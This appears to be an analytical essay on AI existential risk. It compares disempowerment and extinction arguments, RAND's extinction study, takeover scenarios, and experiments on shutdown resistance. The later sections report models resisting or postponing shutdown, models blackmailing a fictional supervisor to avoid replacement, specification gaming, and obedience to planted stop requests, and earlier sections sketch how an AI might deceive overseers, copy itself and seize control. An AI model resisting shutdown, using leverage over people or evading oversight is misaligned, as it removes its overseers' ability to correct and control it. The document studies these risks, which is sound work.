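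If AI systems could do nearly all jobs better and more cheaply than people, companies that kept their human staff would lose business to competitors that did not. Wages would fall, and the government would get most of its revenue from taxes on AI companies. It would then have less to gain from educating people or listening to them, and it could use AI to watch them and put down protests. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' consent.

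Culture could change in a similar way. In the past, an ideology that destroyed its believers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it. An early, mostly harmless example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes threatening personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. News stories and online posts about Sydney became training data for later models, and even models from other companies can now easily imitate it.

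Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a democratic government tried to protect people from these economic changes, for example by taxing AI companies and giving everyone an income, it would only move the problem from the economy to politics. People would then depend on the government for everything, and it would no longer need their taxes. Meanwhile, companies would use their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion.

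People could lose control while growing richer. Suppose people direct 90 percent of the economy and AI systems direct the rest. If the human part grows by 3 percent a year and the AI part by 20 percent, after 30 years the human part is about 2.4 times its original size but only 8 percent of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, people cannot meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces the same path from lost jobs to people who cannot afford to survive, and classifies it as unintentional and caused by many systems rather than one.

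The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that institutions serve people only while they need them. Pensioners do little paid work, yet rich countries spend heavily on them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners are protected by younger voters who have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Norway, which remains a democracy despite its great oil wealth, is harder to explain this way. But it was a democracy before it found the oil, and its government still needs citizens as workers and taxpayers. Norway's case therefore suggests that good institutions can survive when a government depends less on its people, but not that they would survive if it did not need them at all.

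Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the danger worse. People would interpret what was happening, organise and fight back, and their expectations alone could change the outcome, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. The objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not coordinate, and answer that competitors would overtake any company or country that held back. But they say little about movements that might change what companies and governments want. The timing of such movements matters a great deal, since a general strike, for instance, would be powerful only while employers still needed workers.

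Resistance could also be dangerous in itself. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean an abrupt break in society that people cause because they expect very powerful AI. De Garis's war over artilects would be an extreme example, since it would begin before anyone had built one.

### Capability, disposition and deployment

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*, Bengio, Hinton and 23 colleagues (2024) consider AI systems that outperform people in many critical areas and can act on their own. Such a system might have harmful goals because someone chose them or because its training went wrong. It could then win people's trust, acquire money, make allies and copy itself to servers around the world. Bengio and colleagues add that AI systems would not need to plot for influence if competition led people to give it to them.

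Bengio and colleagues warn that a loss of control could end in humanity's marginalisation or extinction. They say little about the difference between the two, and their proposals do not depend on it. They want AI companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and governments to be ready to halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

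The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats active loss of control as dependent on three conditions. AI systems must be capable of undermining human control, they must be disposed to do so, and people must deploy them in settings that give them the opportunity. The abilities it lists include planning, deceiving people, recognising tests, evading oversight and making working copies of themselves. Experts don't generally agree on which combination would be enough, but a system would have to use several of these abilities together, over a long time and against people trying to stop it.

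The report concludes that current systems show early signs of these abilities, but not enough to cause a loss of control. They lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers for their copies. However, the report appeared in February 2026, and its replication results come from older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. In May 2026 METR estimated that a newer model succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which is about as long as METR's tests can reliably measure. The report's conclusion is therefore better evidence about the systems of 2025 than about those of late 2026.

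The report is less definite about how AI systems are disposed to behave. They have sometimes behaved in ways that nobody intended, but it is unclear whether this is a sign of worse behavior to come, or whether current research will be enough to prevent it. There is some early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in how people reward them.

People have the most direct control over deployment. In the report, deployment covers how critical the system's surroundings are, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot that cannot open accounts or run code has few ways to escape, whatever its goals. The same model could be far more dangerous if a company let it manage cloud computers. The company can quickly remove those permissions, but it may lose money, and competitors may not follow.

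Nobody has established how capable or how prone to misbehave a system must be before precautions should become compulsory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026) devotes a section to assessing loss-of-control risk.

### The arguments side by side

The first five rows of this table are the premises of the extinction argument:

| | De Garis | Yudkowsky and Soares | Carlsmith | Christiano | Kulveit and colleagues |
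|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Human-level machines** | Needed | Needed | Needed only for some tasks that bring power | Needed in many fields | Needed in most jobs and public roles |
| **2. Self-improvement far beyond human ability** | Needed in 1990; later, better hardware may be enough | Superintelligence needed, by any route | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| **3. Goals escape human control** | True by definition | Training instils the wrong goals | Needed | Needed | Not needed in any single system |
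| **4. A reason to kill people, or indifference** | Random change, scarcity or contempt | Indifference | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| **5. People cannot stop them** | Assumed | Superintelligence wins | Power-seeking outpaces correction | Systems deceive people or fail together | Competition defeats those who hold back |
| **Speed** | Sudden in 1990, decades in later versions | Not essential | Any, but faster is worse | Slow, perhaps with a sudden end | Slow |
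| **Number of AI systems** | One or many | One is enough | One or many | Many | Many |
| **Intent** | Unpredictable | Pursuit of its own goals | Power | None at first, influence later | None |
| **Reversibility** | None | None | Possible after early failures | Possible at first | Possible at first |
| **End state** | Possible extinction | Extinction | Disempowerment | Disempowerment | Disempowerment, possibly extinction |

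Yudkowsky and Soares are closer to Carlsmith than to de Garis on the question of goals, since their argument and Carlsmith's both rely on training that goes wrong. But they share de Garis's conclusion because they expect the machine to be so much more capable than people that nobody could resist it. Carlsmith's systems, by contrast, may have to compete with people, bargain with them or wait. The scenario from Kulveit and colleagues is furthest from the extinction argument, because it needs no disobedient machine.

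### Removing one premise at a time

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual case for extinction in five steps, one of which is an intelligence explosion. Removing that step takes away support only for the last one, the claim that a superintelligence would defeat any attempt to regain control.

Slow self-improvement would rule out the take-off de Garis described in 1990, but not the denser hardware in his later version. It would barely weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, as long as someone eventually builds a superintelligence. Carlsmith's argument would also still hold, but his estimate of the risk should fall because people would have longer to learn from accidents. The effect on the arguments of Christiano and of Kulveit and colleagues is less clear. Slow progress gives people time to object, but it also gives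 companies and governments time to become dependent on AI before anything alarming happens.

If no AI system seeks power, Carlsmith's argument fails, and so does Christiano's scenario of sudden collapse. Most of Yudkowsky and Soares's case also fails, because a machine that does not try to gain resources has little reason to take them from people. De Garis's remaining scenario is that artilects kill people out of contempt. The slow decline that Christiano described could still happen, since a system can pursue a misleading target without seeking influence. The argument by Kulveit and colleagues is unaffected because it does not depend on AI seeking power.

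If the machines always leave people alive, de Garis is wrong about extinction, and so are Yudkowsky and Soares, although the surviving humans might have no say in anything. The conclusions of the other three arguments would not change. Swoboda and colleagues prefer to reserve "existential risk" mainly for extinction, which would exclude most of what Carlsmith was trying to estimate.

Of the five arguments, only that of Kulveit and colleagues would be largely unaffected if researchers learned to make AI systems do what their operators want. All five would fail if people could always take back control with tolerable losses. Evidence that people can still manage without AI in banking, defence or food supply therefore matters for every column of the table, while evidence about the speed of self-improvement matters mainly for the first two.

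### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne consider the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and will then destroy humanity, and ask how humanity might survive. Scientific obstacles might prevent AI from becoming that powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI systems do become that powerful, their goals might keep them from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones.

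Each of these would prevent extinction by AI if it worked, but some would do little to prevent a loss of control. If progress stopped soon after AI matched people at most work, there would be no superintelligence, and the arguments of de Garis and of Yudkowsky and Soares would fail. But companies could still replace nearly all their workers, and some of Carlsmith's power-seeking systems might already exist. Progress would have to stop much earlier to block the loss-of-control arguments based on these possibilities.

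A ban that covers only superintelligence has the same weakness. Governments could enforce it perfectly while companies handed over more and more decisions to the systems they already had. Preventing gradual disempowerment would require limits on how people use AI, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that such limits would last, because companies will try harder to evade them the more money they lose by obeying.

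Giving AI systems good goals could block both Carlsmith's argument and the extinction argument, but it matters which goals they have. The machines in *With Folded Hands* protect people from harm but leave them no control over their lives. Even if every system served its owner faithfully, the owners would still compete with each other. Each could have good reason to replace people with AI, even though all of them might prefer a world in which nobody did.

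Detecting and disabling dangerous AI systems works best when only a few misbehave. It helps much less against gradual disempowerment, because an inspector could examine every system and find nothing wrong. Switching the systems off could also cause a disaster if hospitals and farms no longer worked without them.

In this framework, humanity goes extinct only if every way of surviving fails. Someone who gives each of the four ways a 20 percent chance of working when the others have failed ends up with a 41 percent chance of extinction. The same person might doubt each of Carlsmith's premises just as much and get a tiny chance of catastrophe. Scepticism about every detailed claim therefore lowers the estimated risk under Carlsmith's method and raises it under this one. This is a good reason to try both methods and to distrust either answer if they are far apart.

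### Distraction, human frailty and checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues examine three objections that are common in the media but rare in academic journals. One is the Distraction Argument, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from the harm AI already does, such as spreading misinformation, discriminating against people and invading their privacy. Critics including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru say such talk helps technology companies present themselves as responsible while attracting investment and avoiding regulation.

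Swoboda and colleagues reply that the critics have not shown that warnings of extinction attract investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Technology executives sign public warnings about extinction, but so do academics, politicians and people from charities. Even if the warnings did attract investment, some of the money could go towards fixing present harms.

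Politicians have limited time, so some distraction is possible. But the distraction objection is about priorities, and it could be right even if every premise of the extinction argument were true. It also has little force against Kulveit and colleagues, whose scenario begins with lost jobs, corporate lobbying and manipulative media, much the same problems the critics want governments to address.

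According to the Argument from Human Frailty, any disaster would be the fault of greedy companies, careless engineers and reckless governments rather than machines, so the remedy is to change how people behave. Nearly all of this is compatible with the loss-of-control arguments. Carlsmith's second premise is about human incentives, and competition between people drives the whole process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. But people may be unable to solve a problem they caused. If a careless company releases a system that copies itself around the world, punishing the company will not remove the copies.

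According to the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument, people will have many chances to intervene before AI can threaten humanity. This is the most serious of the three objections because it challenges the premise that all five arguments in the table share. It is more convincing if progress is slow. Carlsmith gave it considerable weight, and his estimate was only 5 percent in large part because he hoped people would learn from early failures.

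A checkpoint helps only if people recognise it and are willing to act. Christiano pointed out that if people handle small failures successfully, they might never face a medium-sized one that frightens them into stronger measures. Gradual disempowerment may never produce an obvious moment to stop, since each step could look like an ordinary business decision. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest creating checkpoints by tracking AI's share of GDP, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand.

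## Scenario studies of how humanity could die out

Humanity could permanently lose control of AI and still survive. For extinction to follow, AI must be able to kill everyone, including people who live far from any city and people who hide. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that even an unprecedented global disaster would strike people scattered across the planet in very different circumstances. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why none of them would adapt. Public discussion often leaves out this explanation. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people who estimate the chance of "doom" mean the death of every human, while others include the collapse of civilisation.

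### RAND looks for a counterexample

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the study, described it in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", and tried to refute it. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, but did not consider whether it would try.

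Although one convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, failing to find one among three would not prove it, because a fourth method might work. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easy to defend, since it would hold even if someone found a method with a one in three chance of killing everybody.

Vermeer's team at RAND considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could give it a part in launch decisions, it could deceive the people who make those decisions, or it could gain control of the weapons without permission. The team expected survivors even if all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads went off. People are too numerous and too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The Sociable's *RAND wargames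 to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study as finding "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war.

RAND was less sure about pathogens. It could not tell whether they were a likely cause of extinction, but it could not rule them out. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, so the AI would need another way to reach them.

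The third case was deliberate damage to the climate. People could survive ordinary global warming by moving towards the poles, but far more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and some last for centuries. RAND concluded that producing them on an industrial scale could make the whole planet uninhabitable, and that this might refute its hypothesis. However, the team was unsure what AI would contribute. Whoever did this would have to run a very large chemical industry for years and hide it from international monitors, which would be difficult with or without AI.

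The study lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it without noticing its aim, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer wrote that an AI lacking any of these would fail. The need for maintainers protects people at present because data centres and power stations depend on human workers. An AI that killed most people would soon lose its electricity, while many people were still alive. This protection weakens as robots take over more of the work.

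The first requirement, that the attacker must want extinction, is more doubtful. It holds in RAND's own cases, since a secret chemical industry would not wipe out a species by accident. But a machine that covered the land with factories or blocked out the Sun could kill everyone without intending to.

### From 99.99 percent to everyone

A disease that killed 99.99 percent of the world's 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the species. To leave only 4,000 people, a catastrophe would have to kill all but one person in two million.

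It also matters where the survivors are. If the 800,000 were spread evenly, a city of a million would have about a hundred, most of them strangers to each other and surrounded by the dead. If the disease had instead missed a few remote islands, the survivors would still have their families, farms and boats. A real catastrophe would probably leave many survivors like these islanders, because isolation would have protected them. Killing the last few would therefore be much harder than killing the same number at the start.

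RAND also gave two reasons to be less confident that people would survive. An attacker could combine several methods, so each could be less deadly. A small population without modern technology would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Even so, extinction would not be certain. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a population that can no longer reproduce from one that has already died out, because what happens in between depends on biology and the remaining technology.

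### An AI that is already in charge

Critics of the RAND study reply that a conqueror rarely has to kill most of the people it conquers. In May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Dutch population, and the Netherlands then surrendered. An AI might take control in the same way, by showing that resistance was hopeless. It could then exterminate people by any method, over centuries if necessary, because nobody could stop it.

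This is a strong reply to RAND's list of requirements. An AI that already governed the world would control the physical systems and have little need to hide. It could order people to build the robots that would later replace them. The obstacles RAND lists are serious for an AI that launches a sudden attack while people can still fight back, but most of them don't apply to one that already governs the world.

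An AI with unlimited time would still need a motive to end humanity. If an AI in control had a 1 percent chance each century of deciding to do so, the total chance over 10,000 years would be 63 percent. But that is true only if the danger stays constant, and an AI that wanted people alive would have just as long to protect them. Its control could also end if it broke down or lost a war with another AI. The German occupation of the Netherlands ended after five years, but foreign armies drove the Germans out, and humanity as a whole would have no outside army to free it.

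If loss of control is permanent, the difficulty of killing everyone matters much less than RAND supposed. The outcome then depends mainly on whether the AI has any reason to kill everyone, which is premise 4.

### Who would intend it?

RAND's attacker wants everybody dead. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider a wider range of cases. By "omnicide" they mean the killing of all or almost all humans, which excludes a slow decline in births. They first ask whether anyone intended to kill. If so, they ask whether the intention belonged to a state, another institution, a few individuals or an AI. They wrote a story for each of the five possibilities:

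| Who intends to kill | What happens | Who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Robots gain legal rights and come to dominate work, trade and elections. Farmland goes to solar panels and other infrastructure for machines | Most of the remaining people, mainly by starvation |
| States | Governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically, and small incidents grow into a world war | Almost everyone |
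| Institutions | Robotics companies fight their own governments, and one of them releases a pathogen | Most people |
| Individuals | Groups that want humanity gone practise in realistic simulations, then attack | Most or all people |
| AI | AI systems take power, build an economy that can run without people, and use living things as raw material | Everyone |

The five classes cover every possible case only because any killing is either intentional or not, and this does not make any of them likely. The boundaries between them are also not always clear. In the story where nobody intends the deaths, most of the deaths come from hunger, but machines also deliberately kill people who riot.

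Critch and Tsimerman count a killing as intentional even if the killer meant to kill far fewer people. In their drone war, no government wants humanity to die out, so extinction happens without RAND's first requirement being met. The drones obey their owners, and the AI that helps a company or a terrorist group might be obedient too. Making AI obedient would prevent the last scenario in the table, but it could make the middle three easier to bring about.

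Only the last story clearly ends with nobody left. The others stop at "most" or "almost all", or leave the matter open, and RAND's arithmetic shows how much that difference matters. The farmland story is a version of gradual disempowerment that ends in mass death. Its further weakness is that farming would have to collapse nearly everywhere, since one country that kept its farms and could defend them would be enough to save the species.

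### An Earth where people cannot live

Critch had already made a more general argument with David Krueger in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They call an AI system *prepotent* if it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has and people could not stop it even if they all agreed to. A virus can kill an animal far more intelligent than itself because it only has to get past the immune system. Similarly, an AI system might be unstoppable because it copied itself too quickly or was very good at persuading governments to hand over their resources.

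Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complicated food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars. Critch and Krueger conclude that many of the large changes a prepotent AI might make would eventually kill everyone, even if each change is unlikely. If there were 50 independent ways for the Earth to become uninhabitable, each with a 2 percent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 64 percent. Changes like these would also kill people on remote islands whom an attacker might otherwise fail to reach, since they breathe the same air as everyone else.

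But the figure of 64 percent holds only if the 50 risks are independent, and they probably are not. A machine that preserved the oxygen would probably preserve the water too. If one careless decision led to all 50 changes, the chance of extinction could be as low as 2 percent.

Critch and Krueger compare an AI picked at random to a planet picked at random, on which a human would almost certainly die. Thorstad's objection to reshuffled rewards applies here too, because people will train the AI rather than pick it at random, and it will start from a planet that already supports them. ARCHES accepts that the danger depends on how much effort goes into making such systems safe, but leaves open how much would be enough. The argument is most convincing for machines that neither care about people nor need the conditions people live in.

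### Two takeover stories

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, gives a much more detailed account. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) describe it as an extrapolation of current trends in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*. In the story, AI comes to do most of the research at a leading American company during 2027. The company then finds signs that its newest system is misaligned, and can either slow down to investigate or keep racing against China. The scenario has an ending for each choice.

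In the race ending, the company carries on, and the system designs its successor to be loyal to it rather than to people. The successor becomes a trusted adviser to the government and makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart that appears to bring peace. Both countries then let their AIs build huge numbers of robots. In 2030, when the robots can run the economy alone, the AI kills most people with a biological attack and uses drones to hunt down survivors.

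This story requires very fast recursive self-improvement, goals that stay wrong through every attempt to correct them, officials who ignore a warning, and factories that can produce a robot workforce within a few years. If one accepts all that, the story is a fairly good answer to RAND. Governments give the AI the factories and people help build their own replacements, so it does not have to seize the physical systems or find a secret way to operate without maintainers. The killing itself is much less well supported. By then the AI has already won, and it kills people because they are in the way, though it could presumably work around them.

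Yudkowsky and Soares also tell a takeover story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their AI, Sable, is not yet superintelligent when it escapes from the company that made it. It acquires money, computers and human helpers, and it causes an epidemic that makes people depend on AI for treatment. Later it becomes far more intelligent and no longer needs people, who die as it uses the Earth for its own purposes. The story relies on nobody noticing the escape in time and many people helping an AI whose plans they do not understand.

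Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events will unfold as they do in Sable's story. Yudkowsky has often compared facing a superintelligent AI to playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can predict that the program will win but not which moves it will make. The comparison is fair if both sides have similar resources. But a beginner who starts with several extra pieces can beat a champion, and people start with nearly all the world's factories, armies and power stations. Sable's story is useful because it describes how an AI might acquire the resources it lacks.

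Detail can make a story seem more likely than it is. In an experiment from the 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The second group gave the higher probability because the invasion gave them a reason to expect a break, even though it was only one of many possible causes.

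The same thing can happen to readers of a takeover story. If a story has ten steps, each 80 percent likely, the whole story is only about 11 percent likely. Yet each step may seem reasonable as one reads it, and a vivid ending can make the earlier steps seem to have been leading there all along. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step does not support a whole pathway. For instance, measurements of AI research bear on the opening of *AI 2027*, but no trend data exist for an AI's decision to kill everyone.

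As with Carlsmith's premises, a low probability for one route does not rule out the others. Critch and Tsimerman wrote their stories partly because people who hear about the danger keep asking "But how?" It is unfair to demand details and then dismiss the answer for being too detailed. A good story can refute the claim that something could never happen and reveal assumptions left unstated in a general argument, but it cannot show how likely the ending is.

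### Would an AI in control bother to kill people?

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects an indifferent AI to kill people for much the same reasons as Bostrom's pi machine. Like de Garis, he imagines a machine that surrounds the Sun and leaves the Earth to freeze. He adds that the machine would gain by taking both the Sun's energy and the much smaller amount in plants and animals, as long as each was worth more than the effort of collecting it. Killing people could also be easier than watching them forever in case they built a rival.

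In a reply, Christiano agreed that a takeover might well cause billions of deaths. He put the chance at about 50 percent rather than 99, and thought Soares had not explained why it should be 50 percent rather than 1. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's total resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Leaving the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion into space by about a month. Distant galaxies move out of reach as the universe expands. If this removes about one part in five billion of the reachable resources each year, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 60 billion.

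Christiano worked out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and most people would give up more than that for something they hardly care about. People already spend far more on protecting nature or showing respect to gods they do not believe in. Even a very slight wish to keep people alive could therefore outweigh what an AI would gain from killing them, but a very slight wish to be rid of them would be enough to outweigh the effort of killing them. Christiano thought the important question was which of these slight preferences an AI would have, and he thought Soares had not tried to answer it.

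Soares replied that his essay was only about an AI with no concern for people. He also thought that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it became more capable, would be almost as hard as making it share human values completely. The AI might end up caring about something that only resembled people. Someone trying to preserve nature might redesign it so that animals no longer suffered, and an AI might "preserve" humanity in a similar way. The race ending of *AI 2027* describes a similar outcome, with humanlike creatures engineered to approve of whatever the AI does.

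Christiano's view of how minds form preferences is more plausible for systems trained on human writing than for a machine that cares only about pi. Human writing is full of concern for people, so an AI trained on it is less likely to be completely indifferent to them. But an AI whose concern for people is faint and distorted could still bring about a future in which the original humans are gone.

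An AI might also keep people alive to trade with them. Economists have shown that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this assumes that the stronger party cannot take what the weaker one owns. If an AI could take the land that feeds a worker and use it to make more than the worker does, it would do worse by trading. Soares answered the trade argument with the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply once cars replaced them. Most of the horses that remain are kept because people like them, which suggests that human survival would also depend on what the AI cares about.

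Christiano mentioned a stranger kind of trade, in which people in a future where they kept control might create simulations where an AI wrongly believes it has won, and reward it if it treats people kindly. An AI that had really won could not be sure it was not in one of these simulations. If it thinks the chance of this is one in a million, and sparing people takes a billionth of its resources, then sparing them is worthwhile if the reward is worth more than a thousandth of those resources. Soares found such arguments implausible, though he did not rule them out. They depend on people elsewhere being able to deceive and reward a superintelligence, and a very capable AI might have good reason to think it was not being tested.

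An AI would give up little by sparing people, mainly because it is assumed to be in no hurry. Christiano thought the most likely cause of extinction after a takeover was a war between AIs. A few days' delay would hardly matter to an AI with no rivals, but it could decide a war, and each side might strip the Earth to get ahead of the other. An AI too weak to be sure of victory might also kill people during the takeover because it had no other way to control them. Soares does not expect long wars, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, a war between AIs is less likely to cause human extinction.

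People could also die as a side effect of industry, which Christiano found more important and easier to believe than a shell around the Sun. Heat alone might be enough. People use about 20 terawatts of power today. If machines doubled that every year with a source such as nuclear fusion, the waste heat after ten years would equal about a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs and would warm the planet by about 10 degrees Celsius. Two years later the warming would be about 35 degrees. This simplified calculation ignores how the climate would respond, but it shows how quickly fast growth on Earth could become deadly. A machine with any concern for people could move its factories into space, though one that was fighting a war might not wait to do so.

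Another participant in the discussion guessed that a misaligned AI that took over would have a 50 percent chance of killing more than 99 percent of people, and that if it did, there was a two in three chance it would kill everyone. Together these give a one in three chance of extinction after a takeover, which the participant later thought was too high. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt similarly expects a takeover to kill a large fraction of people but thinks literal extinction is unlikely.

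Greenblatt calls his notes very speculative, and he does not think the chance of extinction after an AI takeover should change most people's decisions much. He argues that a takeover would be terrible and worth preventing whether that chance is 10 percent or 90 percent. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to work on AI safety, but less convincing for a government deciding how much to risk to stop a takeover. A war that killed a billion people might seem justified if the alternative were extinction, but it would be much harder to justify if most people would survive under the machines. De Garis's Terrans go to war because they assume the alternative is extinction.

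## Experiments on AI goals, shutdown and self-preservation

Whether an AI that took over would spare people depends on its goals. Nobody can determine those goals by inspecting the billions of numbers inside a network, so researchers test AI systems in situations where a bad goal would change their behavior. In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) called the results available in October 2023 concerning but inconclusive.

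The strongest evidence was for *specification gaming*, in which an AI system does what its developers literally asked for instead of what they wanted. For example, OpenAI rewarded an agent for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, and it drove in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more than finishing the race. Evidence was weaker for *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere. One agent learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. In new mazes it went to the corner, but nobody could tell whether it was trying to reach the corner or just had a habit of heading that way.

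Hadshar knew of no AI system that had sought power in the real world. Language models had sometimes produced statements about wanting power or avoiding shutdown, and larger models did so more often, but these statements may only have repeated what people write about AI. Even among the six existential-risk researchers Hadshar interviewed, most thought the evidence for power-seeking was somewhat speculative.

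### An interrupted maths test

In September 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, published an experiment testing whether models would interfere with a shutdown. Palisade gave 13 models a series of easy maths problems, which they fetched one at a time. Partway through, each model was told that fetching the next problem would shut down its machine. It could allow the shutdown and leave the work unfinished, or interfere and carry on.

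According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), the three most capable models in Palisade's experiments, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time. When Palisade also told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 2 percent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent when Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

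Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports instead that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93 to 97 percent after stricter instructions. The figures probably differ because of where Palisade put the instructions. Thorstad's figures are for instructions in the user's message, and models resisted more when the same instructions were in the system prompt, the standing orders a developer gives a model.

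Researchers at Google DeepMind thought that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. As Thorstad reports, the resistance disappeared when they told three models to put shutdown ahead of the maths and explained exactly how to allow it. It did not return when they added that a more capable system would replace the model. In a one-week project for BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, a participant tested both approaches on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's instructions and in none of 100 with instructions like DeepMind's. No failures in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate as high as about 3 percent.

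DeepMind's explanation is a good answer to anyone who saw a survival instinct in these results, since a machine that feared death would be unlikely to accept shutdown just because the instructions were clearer. It is a weaker answer to Omohundro, whose chess robot doesn't fear death but resists being switched off because it could no longer play chess. A model that interferes with a shutdown to finish its maths is following the same reasoning. The results with clearer instructions show that these models prioritise obeying over finishing, which is reassuring as long as people think of the right instruction beforehand.

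Thorstad adds that nothing serious was at stake in the maths test, that it was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. The point about Grok 4 is fair only for the runs in which Palisade told the models to allow shutdown. Without that instruction, three models from two companies resisted shutdown nearly every time.

### Sixty-three thousand requests to stop

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models on a much wider range of work. They took 150 recordings of AI agents doing programming tasks and inserted a request to stop at ten points in each, worded in six ways. Across seven models, this made 63,000 tests. The model could check a digital signature to verify that the request came from its operator.

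The models failed to stop in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of programming problems, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent in recorded sessions with real software developers. The highest rate was 11.7 percent, for the small open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B. Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did not exceed 0.4 percent in any of the three settings.

Without the signature check, disobedience on the harder set of problems rose to 47.5 percent for Qwen and from zero to 23 percent for Fable 5. Some of this disobedience was sensible. When Biyani and colleagues hid false requests to stop in files the agents were reading, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Qwen obeyed none. An outsider could easily sabotage a model that obeys every stop request it reads, so a developer would not want perfect obedience without a way to check who sent the request.

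But suspicion does not explain all of the failures. In the sessions with real developers, 61 percent of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Many of the models' stated reasons were about the work. Kimi K3, for instance, postponed one shutdown because it had finished a repair but not yet submitted it.

A model counted as failing if it issued one more programming command, or if it agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone. The second behavior accounted for nearly a fifth of the failures in the developers' sessions. Both are much milder than actively resisting shutdown. People can also stop a system that ignores one request in a hundred by asking again or cutting the power, whereas premise 3 requires a system that resists every method they try.

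If the arguments about instrumental convergence are right, more capable models should resist shutdown more unless developers counteract this tendency. Palisade's results fit this, since the most capable models resisted most. Biyani and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with models from the best-known companies among the most obedient. The two tests are too different to compare directly, and developers may have trained newer models to accept shutdown. If they did, the training worked well in these settings, but its success would not refute the theory.

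### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models in scenarios where a model learns something damaging about the person who wants to replace it. In the best-known scenario, which Thorstad describes, a model reads a fictional company's emails and learns that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96 percent of runs, and three other models did so in about 80 percent. When Anthropic removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict over goals, such behaviour almost disappeared.

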